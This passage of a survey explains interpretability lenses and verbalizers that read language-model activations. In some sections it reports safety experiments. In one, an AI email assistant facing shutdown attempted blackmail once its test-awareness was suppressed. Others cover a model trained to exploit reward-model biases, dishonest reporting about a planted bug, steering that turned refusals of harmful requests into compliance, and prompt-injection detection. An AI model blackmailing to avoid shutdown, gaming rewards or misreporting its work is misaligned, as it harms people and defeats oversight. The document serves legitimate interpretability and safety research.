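This could mean that Llama 2 translates the French word into English, works in English and translates the result into Chinese. It could also mean that the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because the model was trained mostly on English. The logit lens would display "flower" in both cases, since it can only display words.

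Wendler and colleagues favour shared concepts, and support this with a measure of how closely an activation $h$ lines up with the vocabulary rows $w_i$:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, w_i) \text{ over all tokens } i}{\text{average of } \cos^2(w_i, w_j) \text{ over all pairs } i, j}$$

If $E$ were 1, the activation would align with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does. In the largest Llama 2 model, $E$ stayed around 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to about 0.3 as Chinese words moved to the top of the ranking. So even while the lens ranked "flower" far above every other word, most of the activation pointed in directions the lens does not detect. The lens's probabilities don't show this because the softmax compares tokens only with each other. A low $E$ doesn't show what the rest of the activation contains, which could equally be a language-neutral concept or information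 about the prompt.

### What patching shows about English

Patching can test hypotheses that a lens can only suggest. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama 2 7B on pairs of translation prompts, for example "book" from German to Italian and "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt to the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

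- Patching at layers 0 to 11 changed nothing, and the model wrote "lemon" in Chinese.
- At layers 12 to 16, it wrote "limone", which is "lemon" in Italian.
- From about layer 17 onwards, it wrote "libro", which is "book" in Italian.

At this position, then, the model determines the output language a few layers before the word's meaning appears, and one can change the language without changing the meaning. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that found the opposite order.

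The experiment left open whether the model has one representation of "book" for all languages or a separate one for each, and translates between each pair of languages separately. The researchers averaged the activations for "book" from prompts in several languages and replaced the activations for the French word for "lemon" with that average. If each language had its own representation, the average should be a useless mixture. Llama 2 7B still produced the Chinese word for "book", and it translated better from averages than from a single language. The result held in six other models, including Aya 23 and Qwen 1.5, and the models could also write a definition of the averaged concept.

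This is good evidence against separate routes for every pair of languages, but weaker evidence against English as an intermediate step. If a model first translated every foreign word into English, averaging over languages would combine several copies of the same English representation, and the average would still work.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reviews findings that Swallow, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Japanese, and the Japanese model LLM-jp default to their dominant training language rather than English. It also cites evidence of language-independent representations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. English evidently has no special role beyond its share of the training data, but a model could still think in whichever language dominates that data.

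*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) complicates the choice between the two readings. It replaced the activations of individual attention heads during translation. In both Aya-Expanse and Llama, switching the target language to or from English affected the output less than the results for other language pairs would suggest. The paper conjectures that English represents meaning more neutrally, which would explain the weaker effect in both directions. If so, "working in English" and "working in shared concepts" partly describe the same thing, and the disagreement is about how much English-specific information accompanies the concept.

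Other recent work extends the patching method. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applies it to whole generated translations and compares patches from the same sentence with patches from an unrelated one. Patches from the unrelated sentence can change the output language without supplying the right content. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) applies the method to models during training to study how shared concepts emerge.

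On balance, the evidence favours shared concepts over word-for-word translation into English. It is still unclear whether these concepts reflect English habits of thought, which matters for speakers of other languages. Wendler and colleagues suggest looking for such habits in words whose emotional associations differ between languages.

### More than one word ahead

The logit and tuned lenses show only what an activation implies about the next token. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether one activation also contains information about later tokens. For example, GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They wanted to know whether "York" can be decoded from the activation at "in", before the model has written "New".

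They compared four methods. The first trained a linear map from the activation directly to scores for a later token. The second trained a linear map from the activation to the final-layer vector at the later position, then applied the model's unembedding. The third patched the activation into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and let the model continue. The fourth did the same but used ten trained vectors as the prompt instead of words. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, in percent.

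| Method | Next token | One further | Two further | Three further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to token scores | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to a final-layer vector | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Patching into a fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Patching into a trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The trained prompt was most accurate in the middle layers, where it was more than twice as accurate as guessing from common word pairs. So a single activation contains some information about later words, and a linear map misses much of it.

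The figures in the last two rows need careful interpretation. The patching methods also receive the tokens in between, so they already have "New York" when they predict "City". This may be why their accuracy does not fall steadily with distance, as the linear maps' accuracy does. They also use all of GPT-J to decode the activation, including the information about New York stored in its weights. Finally, Pal and colleagues tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably makes later tokens easier to predict too.

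### Lenses for larger models

A tuned lens becomes expensive as models grow. If an activation has $d$ numbers, the matrix for one layer has $d^2$, which for $d = 8{,}192$ is about 67 million. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, introduced a cheaper version called OmniLens. It restricts the matrix to

$$A_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_\ell C_\ell$$

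where $I$ leaves the activation unchanged, $\alpha$ is a fixed constant, $B_\ell$ has $r$ columns and $C_\ell$ has $r$ rows. The lens can thus correct the activation in at most $r$ directions. With $r = 64$, the two small matrices have about a million numbers between them, or 1.6% of the full matrix.

Training also takes a lot of memory, because the KL divergence needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. One option is to compare only the model's most probable tokens. On GPT-2 Small this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes, with little loss at the last layer but a considerable loss at early ones. OmniLens therefore normally computes the exact contribution of the most probable tokens, $H$, and estimates the rest from $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ drawn at random with probabilities $s$:

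$$\hat D = \sum_{i \in H} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p_{t_j}}{s_{t_j}} \log \frac{p_{t_j}}{q_{t_j}}$$

Dividing by $s$ keeps the estimate correct on average. Memory use was 8.2 gigabytes, and early layers suffered much less.

These savings let the researchers train 482 lenses on Llama 3.3 70B, six for every layer plus two more. The lenses covered the inputs and outputs of components as well as the residual stream, whereas earlier trained lenses that read the residual stream covered only one place per layer. The researchers also ran eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, which shows that training is feasible at that size but doesn't show whether the resulting lenses would work well.

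One of their checks shows why it is risky to read the top word of a lens as the content of an activation. On GPT-2 Small, they compared a full tuned lens with an OmniLens that had just as many trainable parameters. The two lenses approximated the model's final output equally well, with average divergences of 0.543 and 0.539, but they agreed on the top word only 79% of the time, averaged over the layers. For the smaller OmniLens with $r = 64$, agreement was 70% overall and 57% at the first layer.

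Lenses can be useful even when individual words are uncertain. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model. Their detector was almost perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler method that used only a middle layer did as well on those five. OmniLens matched the near-perfect results, and on Llama 3.3 70B it caught attacks that the logit lens missed.

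Pettyjohn and colleagues also used the lenses to decide where to intervene. For questions that need two facts, they added a vector to the residual stream to supply the missing intermediate fact. On the 70B model, adding the vector at the layer chosen with the lens achieved 82% of the best possible gain, compared with 66% at the last layer.

For toxic language, however, the lens was a poor guide to which components to change. The researchers ranked the components of an 8-billion-parameter model by how many toxic words the lens found in them, then subtracted a direction for toxicity from each type of component in turn. The ranking by toxic words and the ranking by reduction in toxicity had a correlation of −0.43. Subtracting the direction from the MLP outputs reduced toxicity the most, although the lens found the fewest toxic words there. Subtracting it from the MLP inputs, where the lens found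 many, made the model more toxic.

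## Reading what a hidden state disposes the model to say

A tuned lens learns which words tend to follow an activation and can do this well without tracking what the later layers do. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how changing an activation would change the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which also reported the spider and Spanish experiments described earlier. Unless another model is named, their results below come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered 0 to 100 by depth.

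### Building the lens

Suppose one pushes the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ slightly in some direction $\delta$. The push passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at the same position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. If the push is small, the shift is nearly linear:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

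The fraction is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in the final vector changes with the $j$-th number in the activation. The researchers computed these matrices on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, then averaged them over the texts, the positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\; t \leq t'}{\text{average}}\; G_x(t, t')$$

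Here $G_x(t, t')$ is the Jacobian for text $x$ from position $t$ to position $t'$. The average gives one fixed matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers after it. The unembedding then turns the result into a ranking of words:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

With a matrix $J_\ell$ that changes nothing, this would be the logit lens.

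The lens averages Jacobians over many texts because a Jacobian from a single text mixes the words an activation generally makes the model more likely to say with effects specific to that text. Suppose a direction raises the score of "Texas" by 1 in every text, and raises the score of "Austin" by 3 only in the one text out of 1,000 that asks for the state's capital. The Jacobian from that text alone would rank "Austin" above "Texas". Averaged over all 1,000 texts, the effect on "Texas" is still 1, while the effect on "Austin" is only 0.003. The lens can therefore detect a disposition to say "Texas" if the occasion arises, even on a prompt where the model never says it.

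The toy example from the logit lens shows how much depends on the matrix. There, the activation (2, 1) gave "Austin" a score of 4 and "Texas" a score of 1.5. Now suppose that the later layers, on average, exchange the two numbers:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The unembedding gives (1, 2) the same scores as in the earlier example of swapped coordinates, so "Texas" now leads with 63%. The activation (2, 1) and the unembedding are unchanged, so only the map between them could have changed the top word. How far a reading can be trusted therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that this map resembles what the later layers do.

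The J-lens can only approximate the effect of the later layers. A Jacobian describes the effect of a small change to the activation, but the lens multiplies the whole activation by it, as if the later layers were linear. Other choices in how the lens is computed seem to matter less. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they held the attention patterns fixed or counted only effects on later tokens. In their tests, ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit and tuned lenses.

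### The J-space

Multiplying the unembedding by $J_\ell$ gives one vector $v_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. These J-lens vectors are directions in the layer's own coordinates. In the toy example, they are (0, 2) for "Austin", (1.5, 0) for "Texas" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the".

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so one can usually build any activation out of J-lens vectors, and in many ways. For example, (2, 1) equals 4/3 of "Texas" plus 1/2 of "Austin", but it also equals 2/3 of "Texas" plus 2 of "the". To make the idea informative, the researchers allow only a few vectors at a time and no negative amounts:

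$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

The J-space is the set of all such sums. The J-space component of an activation is the point in this set nearest to the activation, and the remainder is the activation minus that component. In practice, a step-by-step search called gradient pursuit approximates the component.

The researchers acknowledge that the limit $k$ is somewhat arbitrary, and it can change the result. With $k = 1$, the nearest point to (2, 1) in the toy J-space uses "the", even though "Texas" has the highest score. The experiments set $k$ to 10, 16 or 25. To justify a number around 25, the researchers added vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25. At that size, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in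 activations beyond what random directions explained.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several may describe facets of one object or scene. An experiment with lists of words supports this. When Sonnet 4.5 read unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked in the top 25 at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two did at a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list ranked that high once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read, because the model had recognised the category and the lens ranked its members highly.

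### Swapping one concept for another

To replace word $s$ with word $t$, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, find the activation's coordinates $c$ along them and exchange the coordinates:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$, and the pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ allows for vectors that aren't perpendicular. The rest of the activation is unchanged.

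In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

To test whether any direction that encodes rugby would have worked as well, the researchers made concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component, which had only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled the two parts to the same size, repeated the swap with each, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five answers.

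A similar test covered the unstated middle terms of 90 two-step questions. Each vector was an average over prompts that implied the same term through different clues, minus the average for all terms. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. A swap counted as a success if the answer that fitted the new term ranked first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in top five (%) | Two-step question: new answer first (%) |
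|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| J-space component | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0 | 6 |

For the last row, the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unaltered run, so later layers could not compute the new concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. This removed most of the remainder's effect, which had apparently depended on that process.

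The scaling in the naming experiment affects how to interpret the 59%. At its natural size, a component with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The 59% therefore measures how effective the component is for its length, and may overstate how much it contributes to an ordinary answer.

### Is the result circular?

The lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's words, so it is not surprising that these directions affect what the model says, or that a vector has less effect without them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the definition leads one to expect some relationship with verbal report. They reply that the same directions also do things the definition doesn't mention, and that the concept vectors in the split came from a method that didn't use the lens.

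The second point is only a partial answer, because the split and the clamp still use the lens. The two-step questions are better evidence. A direction that makes the model more likely to say "ant" would not necessarily make it say "6" when asked about legs. It could if the "ant" vector contained some of the "6" vector, so the researchers compared swapping the middle term with swapping the answer directly. Swapping the middle term took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which is hard to explain if it worked only through a hidden copy of the answer.

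The Spanish experiment is the best reply to the objection that the result is circular. Continuing a Spanish passage also consists of producing words, so if the result were circular, the swap to French should have changed the language of the continuation too. The swap changed only the answers to questions about the language, and the model continued the passage in Spanish.

### Steps on the way to an answer

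If the J-space contains steps of a calculation, they should appear in the right order. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and finally 49. Patching in a different value for each step changed the answer at about the same layers.

Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show that later layers perform different operations on these values. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer, because $63 \times 2 + 7 = 133$, while replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer, because $63 + 7 = 70$. If the vector for 63 simply pushed the model towards one answer, both swaps should have given the same result. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

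The lens can also show a word the model is going to use later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model ended the next line with "coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. When "fight" was replaced with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

The researchers applied one swap to several questions to test whether different operations can use the same vector. Replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps put the right new answer first in only 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Swaps failed most often when the original word had been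 weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its vectors for them may not match the J-lens vectors for number words.

### Instructions and the J-space

In another experiment, the model was told to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers. When the model was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The output contained only the copied sentence.

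A control experiment weakens the case that the model can hold a concept in mind on request. Mentioning the concept somewhere in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept raised that rate only slightly, and telling it not to think about the concept barely changed it. Better evidence of control is that the concept appeared much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task.

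Instructions affected the J-space more than the rest of the activation. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "python" rose in the lens. They also built a probe for Python code and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction barely changed the remaining probe's reading, whereas real Python code changed it a great deal. The same was true when they asked the model to imagine a different tense, part of speech or capitalisation.

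Whether a piece of information appears in the lens also depends on what the model has to do with it. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, which requires some record of their length. On one such text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the forties for the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. Results on ten more passages were similar. A lens can therefore miss information that the model is using, even when the model could report it if asked.

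### Removing the J-space

In an experiment described in Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers removed the activation's components along the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disturb its reasoning more than its choice of output. This procedure was narrower than the summary suggests when it says the experiment deleted the J-space entirely.

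With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and finding answers in a passage stayed at or near normal. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could then store the intermediate steps in the text.

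Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, but performance also fell well below Haiku's on TriviaQA, where the model answers factual questions in its own words. Having answer options may matter more than whether the task requires recall. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### Assessments missing from the output

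Because the lens needs no labels, researchers can use it to find things they didn't think to look for. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he plans to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers then removed the directions for these and related words, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180.

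This suggests that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour, although the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds. The researchers report no comparison for this experiment that removed the same number of unrelated directions, so general disruption could account for some of the 13 cases.

The lens also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's top 25 at the start of responses, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a model without this training, and the logit lens found neither word in the trained model.

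A training experiment on Haiku 4.5 tested the link between what a model would say and what it does. The researchers interrupted tasks partway through, asked the model to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. The training covered only the reflections. Later tests did not ask for reflections, but the model became more honest when summarising work in which it had planted a fake software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's score unchanged. The same removal reversed less of the improvement on a second test, which involved hidden deceptive instructions.

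A lens that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that shows something suspicious. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour could bypass the J-space, as line breaking does.

### How the lenses compare

The researchers compared the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses on six kinds of prompt, including two-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. Each prompt involved an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens's score depended on how highly it ranked that concept at its best layer. The J-lens scored highest on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and word associations but substantial on the others.

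The tuned lens came last. On a question whose intermediate was Mars and whose answer was red, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens already ranked "red" first at layer 38 and kept it first in later layers. Its training encourages it to skip ahead to the answer, which pushes the intermediate steps down the ranking. In roughly the first third of the layers, its advantage in prediction came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every input.

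The J-lens also found directions with more influence on the model's output. On two-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. The ranking was reversed for next-token prediction, with the tuned lens best and the J-lens worst through most of the model, so a tuned lens is still the better choice for finding out what a model will output next.

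The test also suits the J-lens in one respect, since every intermediate concept was a single token.

### Early layers and longer words

In about the first third of the layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing for it to read, or the information may be in a form that an average over so many later layers can't recover. Dehaene and colleagues proposed presenting a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at varying contrast, to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond gradually. In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a word's starting vector with a mixture of the vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation reflected the mixture. From about layer 38, where the lens starts to work, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement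 didn't use the lens, so something in the model does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain information that a better tool could read.

A more obvious limit is that the lens can name only single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and someone has to guess the rest. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens doesn't help. The researchers therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote passages that stop just before $w$ would naturally appear, and the researchers averaged the activations at the last token to get $\mu_w$. The word's vector is

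$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. On questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse as the words got longer, while the template lens did about equally well on all of them. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The J-lens vectors for the first tokens of their names could not do this. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

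An oracle lens describes an activation in short phrases instead of words from a fixed vocabulary. One trained model generates the phrases, and another turns each phrase into a vector. The first model is trained to choose phrases whose vectors add up to approximately the activation. On Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that evens out the directions. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!" Phrases like these are easier to interpret than a list of single words, which shows that several concepts are present but not how they relate. The method requires training two extra models.

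### Beyond Claude

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. A commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. It appears in the same collection as the piece by Dehaene and colleagues.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24, then showed words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This matches the pattern in Claude, but it is a single prompt, and the spider-to-ant swap that the article describes was done on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has released code for the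 method, and an online demonstration lets people try the lens on other open models.

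## Language models that describe activations

If a lens ranks "dose", "danger" and "doctor" near the top, the activation may encode a judgment that a dose is dangerous or a prediction that a doctor will call it safe. A verbalizer describes the activation in sentences, which can distinguish these meanings. The first verbalizers needed no training because language models already turn vectors into text. Researchers only had to find a way to give one an activation.

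### Moving an activation into a second prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a general recipe. It needs a second prompt such as this one, in which the question mark is a placeholder:

> cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?

Reading an activation from the Dallas prompt would then take four steps:

1. Run the target model on the Dallas prompt and save the activation at one layer and token.
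2. If necessary, transform the saved vector, for example to fit a model of a different width.
3. Run a model on the second prompt up to some chosen layer.
4. Replace the activation at the question mark with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers run.

The examples set up a pattern of repetition, so the model tends to write out whatever the vector at the question mark encodes. If the vector mainly encodes Texas, the model should continue with "Texas". The model can keep writing, so the reading can be longer than one token. That vector is the only information from the Dallas prompt that reaches the second run.

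In symbols, the researcher chooses a second prompt, a position $i^*$ in it, a layer $\ell^*$ and a map $f$, and makes the replacement

$$\bar h_{\ell^*,\,i^*} \leftarrow f(h_{\ell,\,i})$$

where the bar marks the second run. The logit lens is a special case. The model and the prompt stay the same, $f$ changes nothing, and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. No layers remain after the replacement, so only the unembedding acts on the vector. With a trained linear $f$, the same set-up gives the tuned lens. The repetition prompt differs from both because the later layers do run, and they can convert the vector into a form the unembedding can read.

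This seems to help. On four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the repetition prompt predicted the target model's next token better than either lens from layer 10 onwards. The comparison is a little unfair to the tuned lens, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted their version to reproduce the final vector, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to match the final probabilities.

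Other prompts can test for specific facts. For example, "The capital of X is", with a country's activation in place of X, tests whether the model can name the capital from that activation. On twelve tasks of this kind, Patchscopes clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five. A prompt for a description can show how the model's interpretation of a name changes across layers. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. The first two may reflect the reader more than the target model, since a reader given only the word "Great" might complete it the same way.

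With every method in this family, the layers that process the activation can add information it doesn't encode. For example, if the second prompt asks for a capital and the vector encodes only "France", the later layers can supply "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of later computation.

### Asking for a summary

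Chen, Vondrick and Mao developed a similar method at about the same time in *SelfIE* (2024). Their second prompt has five placeholders in place of a user's message, followed by the start of a reply that introduces a summary of the message. They insert the activation at all five placeholders at layer 3, and Llama 2 70B writes the summary.

Once a model has started a sentence, it tends to keep going. From an activation that encodes only Mount Everest, it might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. To separate the reading from the padding, Chen and colleagues score each token $t_i$ of the summary by how much the activation $h$ raises its probability:

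$$r_i = p(t_i \mid t_{<i}, h) - p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

If "Everest" has a probability of 0.80 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.79. By the time the model reaches "attraction", the earlier words may make that word 90% likely in either case, so its score would be zero. Low scores identify text that follows from earlier text, but they don't identify facts that the reader adds because of the activation, such as "Paris" in the example with France, because those facts would score highly.

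Chen and colleagues tested the method on text adventures like those Li, Nye and Andreas had used for their probes. Given the activation for an object, the model had to choose between two possible states of that object. It was right 60 to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for random guessing. A linear probe needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well.

### A vector out of place

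Both methods assume that a vector from one layer keeps its meaning at another. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption with the usual argument for the logit lens, that all layers share one residual stream, but the logit lens's failures show that the assumption is only partly true.

At layer 3, a token's vector is normally its starting vector plus whatever the first few layers have added. A vector taken from layer 40 and inserted at layer 3 also contains what dozens of later layers have added. It may be much longer, and it may have components in directions that layer 4 has never had to process. It also takes a position that held only the vectors of ordinary tokens, such as words or punctuation, during training. If the model then writes nonsense, the activation may lack the information, or the model may be unable to use the vector there.

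### Training the reader

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) argue that this mismatch makes untrained readers brittle, and they fix the problem by training the reader. Their verbalizer, which they call a decoder, starts as a copy of the target model and learns to answer questions about activations. They released a first version in December 2024, which is why methods from 2025 build on their work.

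Training data is hard to find because nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions. Pan and colleagues create one by controlling the target model's behaviour. They put an instruction before an ordinary question, for example "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and the target model replies in character. Another language model, which is given the instruction, writes questions and answers about the behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". This gives a triple of activations, question and answer. The dataset has 16,732 items, covering goals, personas and facts given in the prompt.

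If the decoder received the activations for the word "pirate", it could learn to read off the word and ignore everything else. In some training examples, it therefore gets only the activations for "What color is the sky?" The task is still possible because attention has already carried some information about the instruction into those activations.

For activations $h$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$, training adjusts the decoder $D$ to maximise

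$$\log p_D(a \mid h, q)$$

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B as the target model. The activations came from layer 15 and went into the decoder at layer 0, which gave the decoder as many layers as possible to process them.

In one test, Pan and colleagues secretly told the target model to play one of 25 famous people and gave the decoder only the activations for the user's messages. The decoder identified the right person in 100% of cases with an easy list and 92% with a list of only scientists. GPT-4, which saw the whole conversation, scored 2.7 percentage points lower on the easy list and 18.7 points lower on the scientists, while SelfIE scored more than 75 points lower on both. Accuracy depended heavily on model size, falling to 30% and 12% when a 1-billion-parameter model was both target and decoder.

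A second test asked for facts about something the text mentioned. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the first 15 layers.

| Fact | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| The country a food comes from | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| An athlete's position | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| An athlete's sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| The company behind a product | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
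| A star's constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

Training clearly makes a model better at reading activations. The figures for probes are less comparable, because Pan and colleagues took them from *Patchscopes* instead of training new probes. It is also unclear what the last column measures, since Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that a model given only the text did equally well on similar questions. The test with hidden personas is stronger, because the user's messages were the same for every persona.

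### Steering through the decoder

The decoder also works in reverse. Since it computes the probability of an answer from an activation, one can calculate how to change the activation to make a chosen answer more likely:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla_h \log p_D(a \mid h, q)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ points in the direction that raises the probability fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To make the target model less biased, for example, one would pair a question about how it should behave with the answer "an unbiased person". In practice, Pan and colleagues backpropagate the gradient to the target model's weights and update them, so the change lasts.

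They tested this on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. The untreated model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 64.3% of pairs, where 50% would be neutral. Steering lowered this to 60.9%, and a standard form of preference training lowered it to 61.7%. Steering towards malicious personas had a much larger effect. The safety-trained model had refused all 30 harmful requests in the test, but it complied with all of them after steering.

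Pan and colleagues take the steering results as a sign that the decoder's answers aren't made up. The results do show that the decoder has learned a real connection between certain activations and certain words, since its gradients would otherwise be useless for steering. But they reflect the decoder's average behaviour, and a decoder with sound gradients can still give a false answer about a particular activation.

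### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a much wider range of tasks, hoping they would answer questions unlike any in their training. An oracle's prompt states which layer the activations came from and includes a row of placeholders and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment.

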